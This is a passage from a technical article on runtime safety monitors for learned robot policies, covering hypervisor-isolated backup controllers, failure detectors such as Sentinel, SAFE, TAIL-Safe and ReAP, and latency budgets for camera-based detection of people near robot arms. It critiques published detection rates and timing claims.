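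The monitor and policy networks can also share a weakness if engineers train both on the same recordings. If nobody leans over the rack in any of those recordings, both networks may fail the first time someone does. Chang and colleagues trained their monitor on simulated runs of the controller it was to supervise, marking the moments when a violation followed within five time steps. Such a monitor learns the mistakes that this controller made in simulation, and it may predict a retrained controller's mistakes poorly.

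*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* favours developing the monitor separately from the model, because safety specialists who did not build the model bring different assumptions. But it also notes that a monitor that looks only at the model's inputs has difficulty predicting where that particular model will fail. This difficulty matters less for a monitor that looks for people near the arm, since a person in the wrong place is in danger whichever policy is running.

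### Two isolated domains on one computer

Separate computers add weight, cost and power consumption, which is a problem on small mobile robots. Nesti and colleagues therefore put both sides on one chip and separated them with a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines. They used a commercial hypervisor called CLARE, and three of the seven authors have positions or shares in the company that makes it.

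The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup controller, and it alone reads the safety sensors and drives the motors. The network can only receive measurements from the safe domain and send back a proposed command. On the team's rover, measurements and commands use separate memory buffers, and the hypervisor prevents each domain from writing to the buffer it reads. If the neural network crashes or an attacker takes over Linux, the safe domain still controls the motors.

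The team tested the design on two machines. The first was a rotary pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. Standing still is no use here, because without constant correction the pole falls. The monitor has to know from which states the backup controller can still save it. The state $\mathbf{x}$ consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. The team calculated a matrix $P$ such that the backup can recover from every state with

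$$\mathbf{x}^T P\,\mathbf{x} < 1.$$

The left-hand side is an instability index. It is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and grows as the pole tips or speeds up. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup controller. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the system from switching rapidly back and forth between controllers.

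This switch is safe only if the set of recoverable states is correct. The team checked the set's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state that the backup failed to recover, although they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The theory also requires the monitor to test the predicted next state, because a bad command can push the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. The team left this test out to save computing time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments.

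Nesti and colleagues timed the parts of the switch over 10,000 samples.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Reading the network's proposed command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Calculating the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Full round trip through Linux and the neural network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

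The monitor's decision takes a few millionths of a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting, since the monitor runs every 2 ms and the control program every 4 ms. The round trip through the neural network barely fits into those 4 ms. If the network's command is late, the monitor detects that no fresh command has arrived and can switch to the backup, so it also acts as a watchdog timer.

The second machine, a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, is more like the factory robot. It drove along a laboratory corridor using a laser sensor that delivers ten scans a second. The monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a middle zone, and stops the rover in an inner zone. The monitor lifts the speed limits by itself, but a person has to acknowledge a stop.

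When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 ms between two laser scans. At top speed, the rover would travel up to 0.3 m in that time before starting to brake. In another test, the team simulated an attack by doubling the speeds that the network requested. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without a collision. Communication between the two domains took 10 µs or less in more than 99% of cases, so the isolation added almost no delay.

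These tests make a good case for the switching mechanism, but they involved small networks and no people. The pendulum's network has 769 parameters, whereas a vision-language-action model has billions and would need a hardware accelerator that the team have yet to add. The rover's monitor is also not fully independent of its network. The monitor's side zones are narrow because wider ones would have caused constant false stops in a two-metre corridor. The team consider them sufficient because the network normally cannot request more than 1 m/s, but this relies on the component that the design treats as untrustworthy. The monitor uses the laser and not the camera, but the network steers by the same laser measurements, so a laser fault could give both wrong data. The team recommend an additional check for sensor faults.

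Both domains also share one chip and one power supply. For a watchdog monitor in a factory, where weight hardly matters, a separate computer is probably better.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA sells a product with a similar division, Halos for Robotics, described here from the company's own account. It combines a robot computer called IGX Thor with safety software. In one version, a hypervisor separates a Linux machine for AI from a machine running QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified safety equipment. The chip also contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, which NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3. This goes further than the Sant'Anna design, where only software separates the domains.

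The rating applies only to the island. Stopping for a person also depends on the sensor connection, which NVIDIA lists as SIL 2, and on a neural network recognising the person. NVIDIA supports its case with figures such as 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety and more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip. These figures indicate effort, but they do not measure how many people a monitor built on the system would miss.

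The "Outside-In Safety Blueprint", part of Halos, resembles the camera in the example cell. It adjusts the robots' behaviour using fixed cameras around the workplace, to protect workers while maximising throughput. The cameras have one-way authority if they only slow robots down. But if the extra throughput comes from robots moving faster whenever the cameras report a clear floor, failing to detect a person becomes much more dangerous. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the computer and software into its own system for detecting people.

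### Slowing, stopping, retreating and handing over

A monitor that fully stops the robot at every alarm is easy to analyse, but each stop interrupts the work. *ROSSMARie* extends an earlier safety language that stopped the robot after any rule violation, such as a person coming too close, and adds ways for the robot to recover without human help. In *Enhancing robot autonomy*, Rizwan sorts the possible responses by whether and how the robot continues. The robot can adapt, for example by slowing down, or recover by retracing its steps or finding another route. It can also stop until the hazard has gone, or stop permanently, for example after falling over.

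Slowing the robot is the mildest response, yet halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing therefore suits an uncertain alarm, as long as the person is still far enough away for the robot to stop later.

Retreating can remove a danger that stopping would not, such as when the arm has pinned a worker's hand against the rack. But retreating may also move the arm towards another person. Engineers can restrict the retreat to the path the arm has just travelled, although someone may have stepped into that path since. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* describes a system meant to replace such hand-written responses. Large models are slow, so the system uses them during normal operation to identify safe destinations and possible dangers. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a route to one of those destinations. Sinha,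 Elhafsi and colleagues deal with the same delay by having the robot's controller keep several recovery plans available while a language model assesses whether an anomaly is dangerous.

Handing control to a person is useful for decisions that can wait. If an arm will hit someone in half a second, no operator can take over in time, so the monitor has to stop the arm first.

A monitor's fast response can be combined with a slower one. In *Reflex-plan* (Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger, 2025), a safety monitor reacts at once and a slower planner then works out how to continue. The team tested this on a robot in a mock hospital. Rizwan's poster gives response times for a medicine-delivery robot at four hazard points. It labels the monitor's times as seconds, with 0.34 and 0.40 for stopping, 0.50 and 0.68 for going back, and 0.88 for slowing down. It labels the planner's two times, 5.05 and 6.43,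 as milliseconds. These units would make the planner faster, but the poster concludes the opposite, so at least one unit must be wrong and the figures are useful mainly for comparing the monitor's responses with each other. If the monitor's times are in seconds, stopping took about as long as the 0.3 s assumed for the example monitor. The robot completed its task at three of the four points, and at the other the planner found no alternative.

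All of this assumes that the robot can stop safely at any moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own, and advises engineers to define an approved way out of each action and test it by interrupting the robot at random points. The article is about withdrawing a robot's permission to act, which Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes from a fault or hazard, but the advice applies here too.

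For example, suppose the arm in the example cell carries a part on a one-metre cable and stops as usual, in 0.4 s and 0.2 m. The part swings about 0.3 m past the point where the arm stops, and can hit someone the arm itself would have missed. A gentler stop reduces the swing but takes longer. If the gripper holds the part by suction, it may drop the part when a stop also cuts power to the vacuum pump.

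A balancing humanoid falls if its power is cut, so the monitor has to request a controlled standstill instead. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the monitor can command this stop, but the robot's learned balancing policy has to carry it out. The robot therefore lacks the simple backup controller that the Simplex architecture relies on.

The argument for one-way authority is also weaker for robots that can fall or swing a load into someone when they stop. An extra stop only wastes time if the robot is an arm bolted to the floor, but with these robots a false alarm can injure a person whom the robot would otherwise have passed safely. Engineers then have to treat false stops as a danger as well as a delay, or give the robot a response that is safe in every position it can reach.

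## Monitors that watch the learned policy

One way for a monitor to detect problems is to watch the images the learned policy receives, the numbers it computes internally and the actions it proposes. Before a policy fails, there are often warning signs, such as plans that keep changing or a scene unlike anything in its training data.

Most of these monitors detect *task failure*, which means that the robot does not complete its job. A task failure may endanger nobody, as when an arm drops a part into the wrong bin with no one nearby. An arm can also strike a worker and still complete its task by placing the part correctly. The detection rates below are for task failures.

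The monitors fall into five families.

| What the monitor looks for | Input | Computation | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | Camera image | Distance from the images in successful runs | Novelty score | The policy fails in a familiar scene |
| Disagreement | Actions from several copies of the policy, or successive plans from one | Difference between the proposals | Inconsistency score | All proposals contain the same mistake |
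| Signs of failure inside the policy | The policy's internal features | Small network trained on successful and failed runs | Failure score | A kind of failure absent from the training runs |
| Bad consequences | Current image and proposed action | Network that predicts what the action leads to | Predicted risk | Harm that the network never learned to predict |
| Lack of progress | Video and a description of the task | Judgement by a vision-language model | "OK" or "failure" | Errors that are fast or hard to see |

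A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold by applying conformal calibration, which a later section explains, to a batch of successful runs.

### Unfamiliar scenes

*Out-of-distribution detection* checks whether the current situation resembles the training data. A network first turns the camera image into a list of numbers $\phi$, so that similar images get similar numbers. In a simple version, the monitor stores the average $\mu$ of these lists over successful runs, along with their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they normally vary. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance

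$$d = \sqrt{(\phi-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi-\mu)}.$$

The covariance gives a change more weight if the training images hardly varied in that respect. For example, if the lighting varied a lot in the recordings but the bin always stood in the same place, a darker image produces a small distance and a displaced bin produces a large one.

Such a monitor needs no examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 comparison of monitors for learned policies, got its best results from two methods of this kind, according to *SAFE* (2025). Both use a trained network to model what familiar data look like. FAIL-Detect covered only policies that perform a single task, and the two methods did less well when *SAFE* tested them on policies that perform many. *SAFE* measured the probability that a monitor gives a failed run a higher score than a successful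 one, which would be 50% with guessing. The two methods averaged 80% and 75% on tasks seen in training, and 71% and 66% on new tasks.

A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated two mobile robots closing a box and changed the size of the box beyond anything in the training data. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs. Three monitors based on image similarity raised an alarm in every run, whether the policy succeeded or failed, so their alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

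In the example cell, a monitor of this kind might stop the arm because someone had replaced the grey bin with a blue one. It might also stop the arm when the worker leans over the rack, but only because the recordings contain no people. If the engineers later added recordings of people walking past to reduce false stops, a person near the arm would become familiar, and the monitor might no longer stop the arm.

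### Action plans that contradict each other

Engineers can also train several copies of a policy from different random starting points and compare the actions they propose. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) tested this with five copies on 480 runs of a task in which an arm picks up a piece of candy. Disagreement between the copies ranked unsafe moments above safe ones only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the policy failed, the copies tended to propose the same wrong action.

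Agia and colleagues' Sentinel monitor compares successive plans from a single policy. The policy plans a chunk of $h$ actions, the robot carries out the first $k$, and the policy plans again from new images. The two plans overlap for $h-k$ actions. If a chunk has 16 actions and the robot carries out 8, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. A policy that is working normally should propose roughly the same movements for those moments.

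Comparing just two plans would be misleading, because these policies choose partly at random. If an obstacle is in the way, going round it on the left may be as good as going round it on the right. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old batch and the new one. If about half the plans go left in both batches, the distance is small. If nearly all go left in one batch and nearly all go right in the next, it is large. Sentinel adds up these distances over the run:

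$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

Here $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the overlapping part of the plans made at step $ik$, and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the same part of the plans made $k$ steps later. The alarm goes off when $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful test runs stay below.

Adding up the distances reveals slight, persistent jitter that no single comparison would show, but it takes time. Suppose the policy makes a new plan every half-second, each comparison adds 0.1 in a normal run, and the threshold is 5. A policy that jitters at 0.3 per comparison crosses the threshold after 17 comparisons, or 8.5 s. That is soon enough to save a batch of parts, but an arm moving at 1.0 m/s can hit someone well before then.

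The distance between a policy's plans can also stay small when the policy is failing. The policy may confidently put an object in the wrong place, or stall and keep planning to stand still. To catch these failures, Sentinel also sends the video of the run so far to a vision-language model, mostly GPT-4o, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons step by step and answers "OK" or "failure". It needs the video to recognise progress, since GPT-4o judged every run of the box-closing task a failure when given only a single image. GPT-4o took 14.0 s on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is making no progress rarely needs immediate intervention.

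The two checks complement each other. When the policy failed erratically in the box-closing simulation, comparing plans caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In simulations where most failures were smooth but wrong, it caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The team then tested the approach on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair, using 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

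| Monitor | Failures caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 10 | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | 8 | 1 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 | 0 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 | 1 | 9.6 s |

The times count from the start of the run and are not warning times, because Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. Ten failures is also a very small sample. A monitor that catches only three-quarters of all failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

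A later test by another group gave much less favourable results. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran the plan comparison on the vision-language-action model π0 in ten simulated household tasks. It caught about 56 of 60 failures, but its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was only 0.58. That implies false alarms in about 78% of successful runs, although the thresholds were meant to give 5% to 25%. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own monitor and may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would have. Still, the gap is too large to assume that Sentinel's 10% false-alarm rate will hold for a different policy without testing it again.

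The same group's measurements suggest that judging progress from video no longer has to be slow. The group adapted RoboMeter, a model trained on many robot recordings to estimate how far a task has advanced, and each estimate took 0.11 s. The adapted model's balanced accuracy was 0.74 for one policy and 0.83 for another, but it gave some failed runs high progress scores.

An alarm does not repair the policy, which may repeat the same mistake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore presents Sentinel together with a method that traces failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them, so that engineers can correct the data.

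### Signs of failure inside the policy

Before a vision-language-action model outputs an action, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the policy's *internal features*. *SAFE* found that these features move into the same region when a policy fails, even if the tasks look quite different. In one example, the features stay outside this "failure zone" while the robot carries a pot and enter it after the robot drops the pot.

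SAFE uses a small network $g$ with one or two layers to recognise the zone. In one version, the network converts the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a number, a function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the monitor adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The developers train the network on runs labeled only as successes or failures. They don't have to mark when a failed run went wrong.

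In simulated tests with three types of policy, SAFE ranked failed runs above successful ones 78% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training. The best method based on distance from successful runs reached 74%. On familiar tasks both reached about 81%, so learning from failures helped mainly with new tasks. Measures of how certain the policy was of its own output reached only 54% to 62% on new tasks.

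When Liu and colleagues tested this version of SAFE, it caught about 51 of 60 failures by π0 but only 37 of 75 by OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model. The false-alarm rate was about 11% for both. They had changed the training labels to make the monitor warn earlier, which lowered its accuracy on OpenVLA. SAFE takes almost no extra time to run because it reads features that the policy has already computed.

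Using the policy's features is convenient, but it makes the monitor less independent, because a frozen camera image would mislead both the policy and the monitor. Retraining the policy also changes those features, so engineers have to train and test the monitor again.

### A safety value for each action

TAIL-Safe, which its developers describe as a safety watchdog, also corrects the policy's actions. It scores each combination of state and proposed action, and if the score is negative, it looks for a better action nearby.

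The number starts from three scores between 0 and 1. *Visibility* is high when the object to be gripped is well inside the camera's view. *Recognisability* is high when the image resembles the demonstrations, judged by the Mahalanobis distance. *Graspability* is high when the proposed action brings the gripper close to a good grip. A small network combines them for state $s$ and action $a$:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, s_i(s,a) - \tau.$$

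The weights $w_i$ depend on the state because the scores matter at different times. The gripper normally hides the object from the camera just before the grip, but it is a bad sign if the object is hidden earlier. With equal weights throughout, the combined score classed every successful run as unsafe. The threshold $\tau$ shifts the combined score so that a positive $h$ means the task is still on course.

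A good score now does not rule out a failure two steps later. Ahmed and Begum therefore train a second network to estimate the lowest score along the rest of the run:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))\big).$$

Here $\pi(s_{t+1})$ is the action the policy will choose next, and the factor $\gamma$ discounts later scores. Suppose the next four values of $h$ are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Without discounting, $Q$ is the lowest of these, −0.1, already at the first step, two steps before the failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the values and get 0.8, a positive total despite the failure.

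The level $Q = 0$ is the boundary of the safe set. If $Q$ is zero or more, the robot carries out the policy's action unchanged. If it is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the action in small steps:

$$a^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal A}\!\left(a^{(k)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s_t,a^{(k)})}{\lVert\nabla_a Q(s_t,a^{(k)})\rVert}\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points in the direction in which a small change in the action raises $Q$ fastest. Each step has a fixed length, $\eta = 0.05$, and the projection keeps the action within the robot's limits. The search ends when $Q$ reaches zero or after ten steps. In a factory cell, an unsuccessful search should trigger a protective stop.

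This works only if $Q$ has a clear slope. A network trained only to predict $Q$ is almost flat far from the demonstrations, where the robot most needs a correction. Ahmed and Begum therefore trained $Q$ to peak at the demonstrated actions and fall off around them, and they limited how steeply it can change. From 200 unsafe starting states, corrections succeeded 20% of the time without these two measures and 100% with both.

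The networks also need to be trained on failures. To collect these without damaging the real robot, the team built a digital copy of the workspace from 100 photographs. In the simulation, they shifted the objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30° and added noise to the actions. The training data came from about 500 simulated runs per task, about 40% of which failed.

In the real-world tests of TAIL-Safe, a Franka arm either picked a particular piece of candy out of a cluttered scene or moved an object into a bowl. Each task had 50 runs with the monitor and 50 without. With the monitor, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% on the candy task and from 20% to 100% on the bowl task. In a separate set of 270 candy-picking runs, the monitor flagged 98.3% of the 118 unsafe runs and none of the 152 safe ones. When individual moments were counted instead of whole runs, it missed 0.84% of the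 unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 1.58% of the safe ones.

An improvement from 25% to 100% is far too large to be chance, but 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Some of the published rates also don't correspond to a whole number of runs. For example, 25.0% of 50 is 12.5. Looking ahead may matter less for detection than expected from the design, because the current score $h$ alone identified unsafe moments as well as $Q$ did. $Q$ had a clear advantage mainly in moments that looked fine but led to failure.

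TAIL-Safe's warnings came an average of 0.41 s before the failure. The arm in the example cell needs 0.4 s to brake, which would leave only 0.01 s for everything else. A corrected action can take effect within one control step of 0.05 s, so correcting the action suits such short warnings better than stopping the arm.

The safe set is *empirical*, based on observed runs rather than a proof. A proven set would be *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, at least one action would keep the robot inside. Proving this normally requires equations for how the robot and the objects move, which TAIL-Safe does not use. Its set contains every state that the trained network rates at zero or more, so errors in the network can make the set wrong. The gradient has the same weakness, because it shows how to increase the network's estimate, which may not make the robot safer. The digital copy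 also does not properly model contact between gripper and object, and it had predicted success in 8% of the real robot's grasp failures. Ahmed and Begum warn that the predictions also become unreliable when objects are further from their usual places than in the training runs.

All three scores concern the object, so a corrected action may improve the grip but also move the gripper towards a worker's hand. The scanner therefore has to be able to stop corrected actions too.

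### Current and predicted risk

ReAP combines two networks, one for mistakes visible in the camera image, such as a mug that has fallen over, and one for mistakes that are still only in the plan, such as when the gripper is about to tip the mug.

The *detector* takes only the current camera images. It condenses them into a short list of numbers $z_t$ and converts this list into a risk between 0 and 1. It learns from whole runs: the target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, because the beginning of a failed run often looks normal. The *predictor* takes $z_t$ and the next $H$ actions that the policy proposes, and estimates what the list of numbers will be after those actions. The detector's final stage then converts this predicted list into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if

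$$r_t^{\text{det}} \ge \delta_t^{\text{det}} \quad\text{or}\quad r_{t+H\mid t}^{\text{pred}} \ge \delta_t^{\text{pred}},$$

where each $\delta_t$ is a threshold that varies over the run.

The predictor does make use of the proposed actions. When the developers trained it without them, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

The next table shows what each part contributes in the ten simulated household tasks, with 150 runs for each policy. The results are from one of the monitor's three training runs and use one alarm setting.

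| Alarm condition | OpenVLA: failures caught, of 75 | OpenVLA: false alarms, of 75 | π0: failures caught, of 60 | π0: false alarms, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk only | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predicted risk only | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either one (ReAP) | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both required | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

Combining the risks catches 83% of OpenVLA's failures with a 28% false-alarm rate, and 85% of π0's failures with a 3% false-alarm rate. For OpenVLA, most of the benefit comes from the prediction. Adding the current risk catches four more failures but raises eight more false alarms. A factory would probably not accept a monitor that interrupts more than a quarter of all successful runs.

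To measure the warning time, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark when each failed run began to go wrong. ReAP's alarms came before this point by an average of 8% of the run's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. In a run of 535 images, 8% is about 43 images, or a little over 2 s at the example camera's 20 frames a second. These averages cover only the failures that ReAP caught, and they depend on when the vision-language model judged each failure to have begun.

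Little of this lead time seems to come from predicting far ahead. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so the predictor covers only the next control step, yet the alarm comes about 43 steps early. With π0, the predictor performed slightly better at ten steps ahead than at one, and worse at twenty or thirty. ReAP probably gives early warning more by detecting early signs of trouble, such as a gripper turned at an odd angle, than by predicting the accident itself.

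The team also ran ReAP on a real robot with two arms, with 40 test runs per task. The balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. These numbers are hard to interpret without separate detection and false-alarm rates. A score of 0.80 could mean that the monitor caught 80% of failures with a 20% false-alarm rate, or all of them with a 40% false-alarm rate. The monitor only recorded its alarms and never stopped the robot, so the tests do not show whether a stop would have come in time. The monitor was fast enough to run alongside the policy. The detector needs about 10 ms, and the predictor adds about 14 ms to the policy's own 67 ms.

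New tasks remain difficult for monitors. When the team trained ReAP on seven of the ten simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50. The competing monitors scored between 0.59 and 0.66. These scores were low even though the team had set all the alarm thresholds on the new tasks. ReAP transferred better to a new policy. After training on OpenVLA's runs, it scored 0.82 on π0, compared with 0.87 after training on π0's own runs. It can switch policies because it uses only images and proposed actions, not the policy's internal features.

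### Errors about which object the robot handles

When a policy handles the wrong object, for example by putting a casting in the tray for finished parts, the robot's movements may look like those of a successful run, and the camera image differs only in a small area. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) addresses such errors by tracking the objects. It is an anonymous manuscript submitted to the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, so its results deserve more caution than those of a reviewed paper.

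The monitor uses a vision-language model and a tracking program to follow each relevant object and the gripper. At every step, it records their positions and velocities, and the distance and direction between each pair. A network trained only on correct demonstrations predicts where the objects and gripper should move next. If, for example, a cup is in an unusual position relative to a plate, the prediction error rises and triggers an alarm. For tasks with fewer than 25 demonstrations, a simpler method compares the objects' paths with those in the demonstrations.

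The team tested the network on laying a table and on sorting waste from a moving conveyor belt. At the table, it flagged 84% of the faulty moments and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones. On the conveyor belt, it flagged 61% of the faulty moments and 7% of the normal ones. A version that tracked each object's path but not the relations between objects flagged only 55% of faulty moments at the table, with 9% false alarms. On the conveyor belt, including the relations raised detection only from 59% to 61%. These rates are per moment, so they are not comparable with the per-run rates for Sentinel or ReAP.

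Because the monitor records only the centre of each object, it cannot distinguish a knife lying flat from one pointing at a worker. It also works only with distinct, rigid objects, not liquids or soft cables, and it can lose track of an object when something blocks the camera's view of it.

### Task failure and danger to people

When the worker in the example leans over the rack, the gripper moves towards their hand as part of an otherwise normal pick. Sentinel's plan comparison raises no alarm because the plans are consistent, and neither does TAIL-Safe, because the object is visible, familiar and easy to grip. Robot-WATCHDOG doesn't track the worker's hand, and every object it does track is in its expected place. SAFE and ReAP may also miss the danger, because they are trained to distinguish completed tasks from uncompleted ones and this task may well succeed. A vision-language model could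 recognise the danger if its instructions mentioned people, but GPT-4o took 14 s to answer, and the monitor has to order the stop within a fraction of a second.

A high detection rate for task failures therefore does not mean that a monitor protects people. Suppose the example robot makes 1,000 picks. Of these, 100 fail and 10 endanger someone, but only 2 of the dangerous picks are also failures. A monitor that catches 90% of task failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs would stop only about 2 of the 10 dangerous picks, because the other 8 succeed at the task and would rarely trigger an alarm. A later section covers other ways these scores can mislead.

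How much safety hazards overlap with task failures depends on the hazard. The overlap is high for dangers that come from the load. The casting held by one corner, for example, is also a failed pick, so a graspability score could serve as the monitor for that hazard. Erratic movements can also be both a hazard and a failure, and Agia and colleagues list knocked-over objects and safety hazards among their results. The overlap is low when a person enters the space of an arm that is working normally, which is the danger that separation distances address.

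Developers could extend some of these monitors to account for people. Ahmed and Begum designed their score $h$ to allow additional criteria, and one could be the distance to the nearest person. $Q$ would then estimate the smallest distance over the rest of the run and turn negative before the arm came too close. To train $Q$, engineers would need simulated people who move realistically, since the person's next step matters as much as the robot's. They would also need a sensor that reliably detects people, including anyone half hidden behind a rack.

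## Monitors that watch for people near the robot

A monitor that looks for people can react to the worker leaning over the rack even when the robot's task is going well. But a camera takes longer than a scanner to trigger a stop, and the monitor can miss a person at almost every step of its processing.

### From light to standstill

Suppose the worker's hand comes over the rack. The table breaks the example monitor's 0.3 s reaction time into steps and adds the braking time. The individual times are invented, like the rest of the example cell.

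| Step | Time | How the monitor can lose the person |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | up to 50 ms | The hand is still behind the rack |
| Exposing the image and sending it to the computer | 70 ms | Darkness, glare or a frozen picture |
| Finding people in the image | 40 ms | Unfamiliar posture or clothing |
| Calculating the position in three dimensions | 20 ms | Missing or wrong distance reading |
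| Confirming the detection in a second image | 50 ms | The second detection fails |
| Deciding whether to stop | 10 ms | A position error puts the hand outside the danger area |
| Passing the stop command to the drives | 60 ms | The connection fails |
| Braking | 400 ms | The arm needs longer to stop than expected |

Much of the delay comes before a network processes the image. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), on a warning system for street junctions, gives 50 to 100 ms for a typical USB camera to deliver the picture, compared with 30.1 ms for detecting people and deciding whether to warn. The camera delay is also easy to overlook. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot, warns that an image's time stamp may record when the image reached the computer's memory rather than when it was exposed. *Toward Real-Time VLAs*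 (2026) reveals such delays by pointing the camera at a screen with a running time code and comparing the code in each picture with the computer's clock.

The network then marks where each person is in the image, often as a set of joints. To locate a joint in the room, the computer also needs its distance $Z$ from the camera, measured along the camera's axis. The sideways position is

$$x = \frac{(u-c)\,Z}{f},$$

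where $u$ is the joint's horizontal position in the image, $c$ the image centre and $f$ the focal length, all in pixels. Suppose the camera hangs 3 m above the floor and a hand is 1 m above the floor, so $Z$ is 2 m. If $(u-c)/f$ is 0.5, the hand is 1.0 m to the side. If the depth sensor measures the floor beside the hand instead, $Z$ becomes 3 m and the computer places the hand at 1.5 m, perhaps outside the area it checks. Depth readings can be missing at edges and on reflective surfaces. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, fill such gaps with a reading from a nearby pixel, which at the edge of a hand might well belong to the floor.

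*Tracking* links the detections from one image to the next. It bridges short gaps in detection, but it can delay the first alarm. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala, 2026) used trackers that report a person only after two matching detections and drop them after more than three images without a match. In the example cell, these rules would delay the first alarm by 0.05 s and drop a hidden person after 0.2 s. The second rule is dangerous if the arm restarts by itself, because it could start moving while a worker is still crouching behind the rack. The stop therefore has to hold until someone acknowledges it.

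The decision program must also detect when results stop arriving. *Zephyron* requires that a lost detection result never silently become a "clear path" message. NVIDIA's Halos camera system discards detections that arrive too late, and a separate program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and dim light. Discarding late detections is safe only if the robot also slows or stops when no fresh ones arrive, since a discarded detection may have reported a person.

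Complete measurements of this chain are rare. *OmniRobotHome* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) timed the full chain in a furnished home with 48 cameras and three robot arms. The images took 45.2 ms to reach the computers' memory. Finding the person's joints took 20.1 ms, waiting for the slowest of the 22 camera views the system needs took 44.3 ms, and combining the views took 21.2 ms. Predicting the person's movement and deciding whether to withdraw the arm took another 67.5 ms. The total was 198.3 ms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm in that time, before the arm has begun to move away.

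*Social Humanoid* (2026) reports a median response time of 308 ms for a humanoid that responds to people's movements, so half the responses took longer. Ding and colleagues measured a delay of 5 to 20 ms just for their humanoid to receive a stop command. The 0.3 s assumed for the example monitor is therefore realistic, though a well-built system could respond faster.

Tests of an older system started timing the robot's stop too late. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) mounted a depth camera 3.45 m above a small arm and stopped the arm when someone came within 0.8 m of its base. With two people present, the arm stopped in 76.2 ms on average. A person walking from the edge of the stop zone would reach the fully extended gripper in 85.8 ms, so the team concluded that the arm was guaranteed to stop in time.

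But they started timing when the vision system sent its result, so they left out the time for exposure, detection and tracking. The margin was less than 10 ms, and at 30 images a second, the wait for the next image alone can take 33 ms. They also used average times and left position uncertainty out of the distance. The arm never fully extended in their routine, which gave some extra room, but the measurements don't support a guarantee.

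### What the slower reaction costs

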